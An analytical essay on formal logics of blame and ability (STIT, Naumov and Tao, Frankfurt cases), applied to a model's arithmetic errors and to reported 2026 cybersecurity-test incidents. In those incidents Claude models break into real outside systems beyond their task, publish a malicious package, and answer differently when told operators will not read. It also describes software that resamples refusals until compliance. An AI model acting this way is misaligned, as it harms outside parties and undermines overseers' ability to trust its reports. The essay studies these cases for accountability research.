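A one-round game cannot represent ignorance that the agent caused. Suppose the driver had switched off a receiver that would have told her the truck's speed. At the junction she had no action that was sure to work, but earlier she had a strategy that would have guaranteed success, which was to leave the receiver on and act on the speed it reported. Whether she could have ensured a different outcome therefore depends on which moment we ask about.

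### Seeing to it that

"Seeing to it that" (STIT) logics start from what an agent actually does. The agent's choice at a given moment leaves only some futures open. In the basic version, *a* sees to it that φ if φ is true in every future that *a*'s choice leaves open. Naumov and Tao contrast their definition with earlier logics of this kind, by Xu and by Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, in which an agent is responsible for an outcome if its actions guaranteed it. The gun owner did not see to the child's death, because leaving the gun out didn't guarantee it. But if the law bans him from having a gun, he sees to it that he breaks the law by having one.

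The stronger version, often called deliberative STIT, adds that φ must not have been inevitable before the choice. It follows that the agent could have done otherwise in a weak sense. Some future without φ was possible, and since the agent's actual choice excludes all such futures, at least one of them belongs to a different choice. But under that other choice, whether φ holds may depend on someone else. For example, a woman who locks her door sees to it that a visitor stays out. She could have left it unlocked, but she could not have ensured that the visitor came in, so by Naumov and Tao's definition she is not blamable for his staying out.

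Another STIT formula, which Naumov and Tao credit to Lorini and Schwarzentruber, expresses that C could have prevented φ:

φ ∧ ¬[everyone outside C]φ

In STIT terms, this means that φ happened and that everyone else's actions alone did not guarantee it. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, use a similar idea for games with many rounds. An agent is *passively responsible* for φ if φ happened and the agent had another strategy that would have prevented it, given the others' actual strategies.

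This is easier to satisfy than Naumov and Tao's condition, because the alternative only has to work given what the others actually did. In the carriage game, suppose that both robots wait at position 0, so the carriage stays there. Robot 1 is not blamable, since it had no action that would have moved the carriage regardless of what robot 2 did. But it is passively responsible, because robot 2 waited and robot 1 could have moved the carriage by pushing. Robot 2 is passively responsible for the same reason. The two together are blamable, because they could have arranged for only one of them to push.

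Parker and colleagues also allow for excuses. They call an agent *liable* only if the alternative would have prevented φ and would have served the agent's values at least as well as its actual choice, whatever the others did. Suppose robot 1 wants the carriage to move. Pushing is better than waiting if robot 2 waits but worse if robot 2 pushes, so robot 1 has an excuse for waiting.

### Frankfurt's standby intervener

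Naumov and Tao base their definition on the principle of alternative possibilities, according to which people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a type of case that seems to refute this principle. A man chooses to do A and does it. If he had been about to choose B, an intervener would have altered his brain so that he chose and did A anyway, but the intervener never has to act. Most people think that the man could not have done B but is still morally responsible for doing A.

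Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the man is not blamable for A, because A happens whatever he starts to choose. He is also not blamable under the version with imperfect information, because it only adds a condition. Nor is he passively responsible for A, because the intervener's strategy is held fixed, and that strategy includes his readiness to intervene.

Under deliberative STIT, whether the man saw to A depends on the intervener. If the intervener was certain to step in, A was inevitable, so the man did not see to it. If the intervener could have held back, A was not inevitable, and the man saw to it by choosing A. The second result agrees with most people's moral judgement, but for a strange reason, since the man's responsibility hardly seems to depend on whether the intervener might have changed his mind.

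One could also describe the outcome more narrowly, as "he did A without any intervention". The man could have prevented that by being about to choose B, so he can be blamed for it. But this is a small alternative to base moral responsibility on, because A would have happened anyway.

A more substantial reply is that the man keeps his general ability to do B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reply to several philosophers who treat abilities as dispositions, including Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara. The intervener removes the man's opportunity to do B, just as taking away a tennis player's racquet removes her opportunity to play. Frankfurt's case is then no counterexample to the principle of alternative possibilities if the principle concerns general ability, but the problem remains if it concerns specific ability.

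The logics express specific ability because they evaluate a formula in one particular game that includes the intervener. To express general ability, the modeller has to remove the intervener and then decide what else to remove.

Software can put a language model in a similar position. Suppose a program discards every refusal and asks again until the model complies. If the model complies the first time, the program does nothing. But if the model had refused, it would still have complied eventually, provided each attempt has the same positive chance of complying. The model therefore could not have ensured that it refused.

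### Four questions about a wrong sum

Suppose a user asks the adding model plainly for 23 + 34, and it replies "47". Could it have ensured the right total?

Whether a policy could have ensured a different outcome depends first on Σ, the set of strategies that counted at that moment. If Σ contains only the trained policy π, the answer is no, whatever the outcome was, because the outcome lies on a path that π allows and Σ contains no other strategy that could have ruled it out. The collapse argument therefore makes "it could have ensured otherwise" false of every network with fixed weights. If Σ contains every possible policy, the claim is true, but it is also true of the model that always replies "7".

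A probability threshold changes the first of these results. Suppose the prompt had asked for written steps and the model had still got the sum wrong. It was following a policy with a 95% chance of success, so at a threshold of 0.9 it could have given the right total, like the golfer who missed an easy putt. When asked plainly, the model had only a 20% chance of success, so π itself doesn't meet the threshold.

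One could then add strategies that the model had some tendency to follow, as Harding and Sharadin suggest. Suppose 10% of its replies to plain questions begin with written steps, and 95% of those are right. The model then had a strategy that would probably have given 57 if we count an opening as available when it has at least a 5% chance, but not if we set the cutoff at 20%.

What the model could have ensured also depends on which situations its input let it tell apart. The question contained both numbers, so missing information is no excuse here. But suppose the second number had arrived without its last digit, as "23 + 3_", and the model had guessed "57" when the user meant 36. No single total is right for every possible digit, so the model could not have ensured a right one. By asking for the missing digit, however, it could have ensured that it did not state a wrong total, whatever the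 digit was. An agent that cannot tell two situations apart may still know how to avoid harm in both.

Does a capability elicited later show an ability that the model already had? Suppose the user asks the adding model the same question again, this time requesting written steps, and gets 57. The weights have not changed. Vihvelin calls an ability "narrow" if it depends only on an agent's internal constitution, so that exact duplicates share it. In this sense, the model already had whatever its weights contributed to the later success.

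However, the later success also depended on a prompt that was absent the first time, so it does not show that the model had a working strategy when it received the plain question. Repeating the plain question many times would give better evidence, because it reveals how likely each kind of reply was at that moment. A success after fine-tuning is even weaker evidence about the past, because the training may have taught the model something.

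The later success is direct evidence that the user could have avoided the wrong total, because she could have typed the request the first time. If she had never heard of asking for written steps, she had a strategy that would have worked but did not know she had it. She is then blamable for the wrong total under the first definition but not the second.

Suppose the developer's software can add a request for written steps to the user's message or delete one, and that this time it passed on a plain question unchanged. Suppose also that a request for steps has no effect if the user asks for a wrong answer. The table shows who could have ensured the right total with at least 90% probability, given that the model was committed to π.

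| | Whatever the others did | Given what the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Model | no | no |
| User | no, because the software could have deleted her request | yes |
| Developer | no, because the user could have asked for a wrong answer | yes |
| User and developer together | yes | yes |

By Naumov and Tao's definition, with this threshold added, the user and developer are blamable together but not individually. By Parker and colleagues' definition, each of them is passively responsible. By monotonicity, the coalition remains blamable if the model is added to it, so a group's blamability does not show that every member could have made a difference. Naumov and Tao think this fits ordinary usage, in which people may blame a whole generation for a trend without meaning everyone in it.

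### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic described three of these incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), then added a fourth in September and published an assessment of how the models had behaved. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Their instructions did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

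| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | A simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down, and later stopped | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
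| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's machine after failing to abort its task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic assessed its own models and has arranged for METR, an evaluation organisation, to investigate independently. Anthropic's assessment covers the first three incidents in much more depth than the fourth.

#### Whether stopping was among the strategies

Every model could have written harmless text at every step, in the weak sense that such text had some probability. Anthropic obtained better evidence by restarting the models from points in the recorded sessions. When restarted just before it committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of five-turn re-runs. So this policy often held back for at least a few turns, but the re-runs do not show how long it would have continued to do so.

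The research model stopped when it recognised a real company, so its policy allowed that. But it stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs from the same point, each up to ten actions long. If ensuring an outcome requires a high probability of it, the model could not have ensured that it would stop there. If each further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of a stop, the model would have had about a 52% chance of stopping within 13 stretches (1 − 0.945¹³). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were independent. If they were strongly correlated, the model might have continued indefinitely.

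The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this, and tried to abort. A fault in Anthropic's testing software stopped it, and it tried seven more times. The model resembles the man in Frankfurt's case in one respect, because the session would continue whether or not it chose to quit. But the fault did not make the model enter anyone's machine, since it could have used up its remaining tokens harmlessly.

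#### What the models could tell apart

The inputs contained much evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original session, the model's written reasoning clearly treated such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. For the research model, during the period when it was weighing the question, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

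Anthropic concludes that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question about each output, without the earlier context. The original model had received an assurance that it was offline, and some of the gap could come from its trust in that assurance.

Anthropic has also withdrawn part of its July account, which relied on what the models wrote to explain what they believed. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to questions about its situation. In one comparison, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and in 27% of replies when told that operators would not read the answer. Tools for interpreting its internal activity found only weak signs of unstated doubt. What the model believed, and what it means for a model to have a belief, are still open questions.

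Formal blameworthiness depends on this much less than one might expect. Let the two initial states be "the outside systems are real" and "they are simulated", and suppose that Mythos 5 could not tell them apart. The car driver had no action that was safe in both of her states, but Mythos 5 could have worked only on its assigned target, which would have harmed no outsider in either state. If that strategy belongs to Σ, the model's uncertainty does not excuse it, even under Naumov and Tao's revised definition. The model might have failed its task by following that strategy.

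Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on what it was told about permission. When questioned at points during the attack, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited re-runs, and adding a record that made the company look more real hardly changed this. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those re-runs the model only read and changed nothing. A direct note forbidding access reduced the figure to zero. The model raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs.

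#### What the later re-runs show about the earlier moment

The edited re-runs are like asking the adding model for written steps after it has failed. In some re-runs, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the latest message, and stopped in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. An unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet always kept it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

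The research model received a different edit, which let it end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. In every re-run, it then gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

These results are good evidence that the same weights could produce restraint, and so that the models had a general ability to stop. They do not show that the models had a reliable strategy for stopping without the added text. The unedited re-runs test that more directly, and their results are much less favourable. Both kinds of re-run are also imperfect evidence about the past, because they keep the model's earlier actions in its context and, when they run for several turns, another Claude model generates the replies from outside systems.

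In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models' lower rates show that Anthropic was later able to train models that avoid such actions more often. They don't show that Mythos 5 could have avoided them, because the newer models have different weights.

#### Who could have prevented the intrusions

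The evidence is clearest on what the people who set up the tests could have done. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. An outside partner built those environments, and Anthropic chose to run its models in them without the usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to block cyberattacks in its public products would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic and its partner together could therefore have prevented the intrusions, and Anthropic alone could very probably have prevented those three.

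Isolation would not prevent every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions, during a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic could also have prevented the incidents by never running the tests, so it is blamable for them in the formal sense even apart from the configuration error. Parker and colleagues' notion of an excuse covers the decision not to cancel the tests, because cancelling would have lost information about what the models can do and so is not at least as good as running them in every case. Anthropic has no such excuse for leaving the environment open if all that matters is running the tests and protecting outsiders, because isolating the environment is then at least as good whatever anyone else does.

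The same rule is too lenient on the models. Suppose Mythos 5 valued finishing its task and harming nobody, with the second taking priority, and suppose we model whether the internet was real or simulated as another player's choice. If it had been simulated, carrying on might have completed the task and harmed nobody, so holding back is not at least as good as carrying on in every case. The rule therefore excuses the model, however strong the evidence that the systems were real. It ignores how likely each case is, which matters a great deal to moral blame.

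During training, Anthropic also had a choice between two versions of Mythos 5, one of them trained with some early exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. It released the version without the exercises, partly because employees found it more usable and partly because there was little evidence at the time that the exercises helped. In a later experiment, a version trained with a broader set of such exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic now considers leaving out the early exercises a mistake. The later result does not show that Anthropic knew how to prevent the behaviour when it made the choice, and nobody has shown that the other version would have left the outside systems alone.
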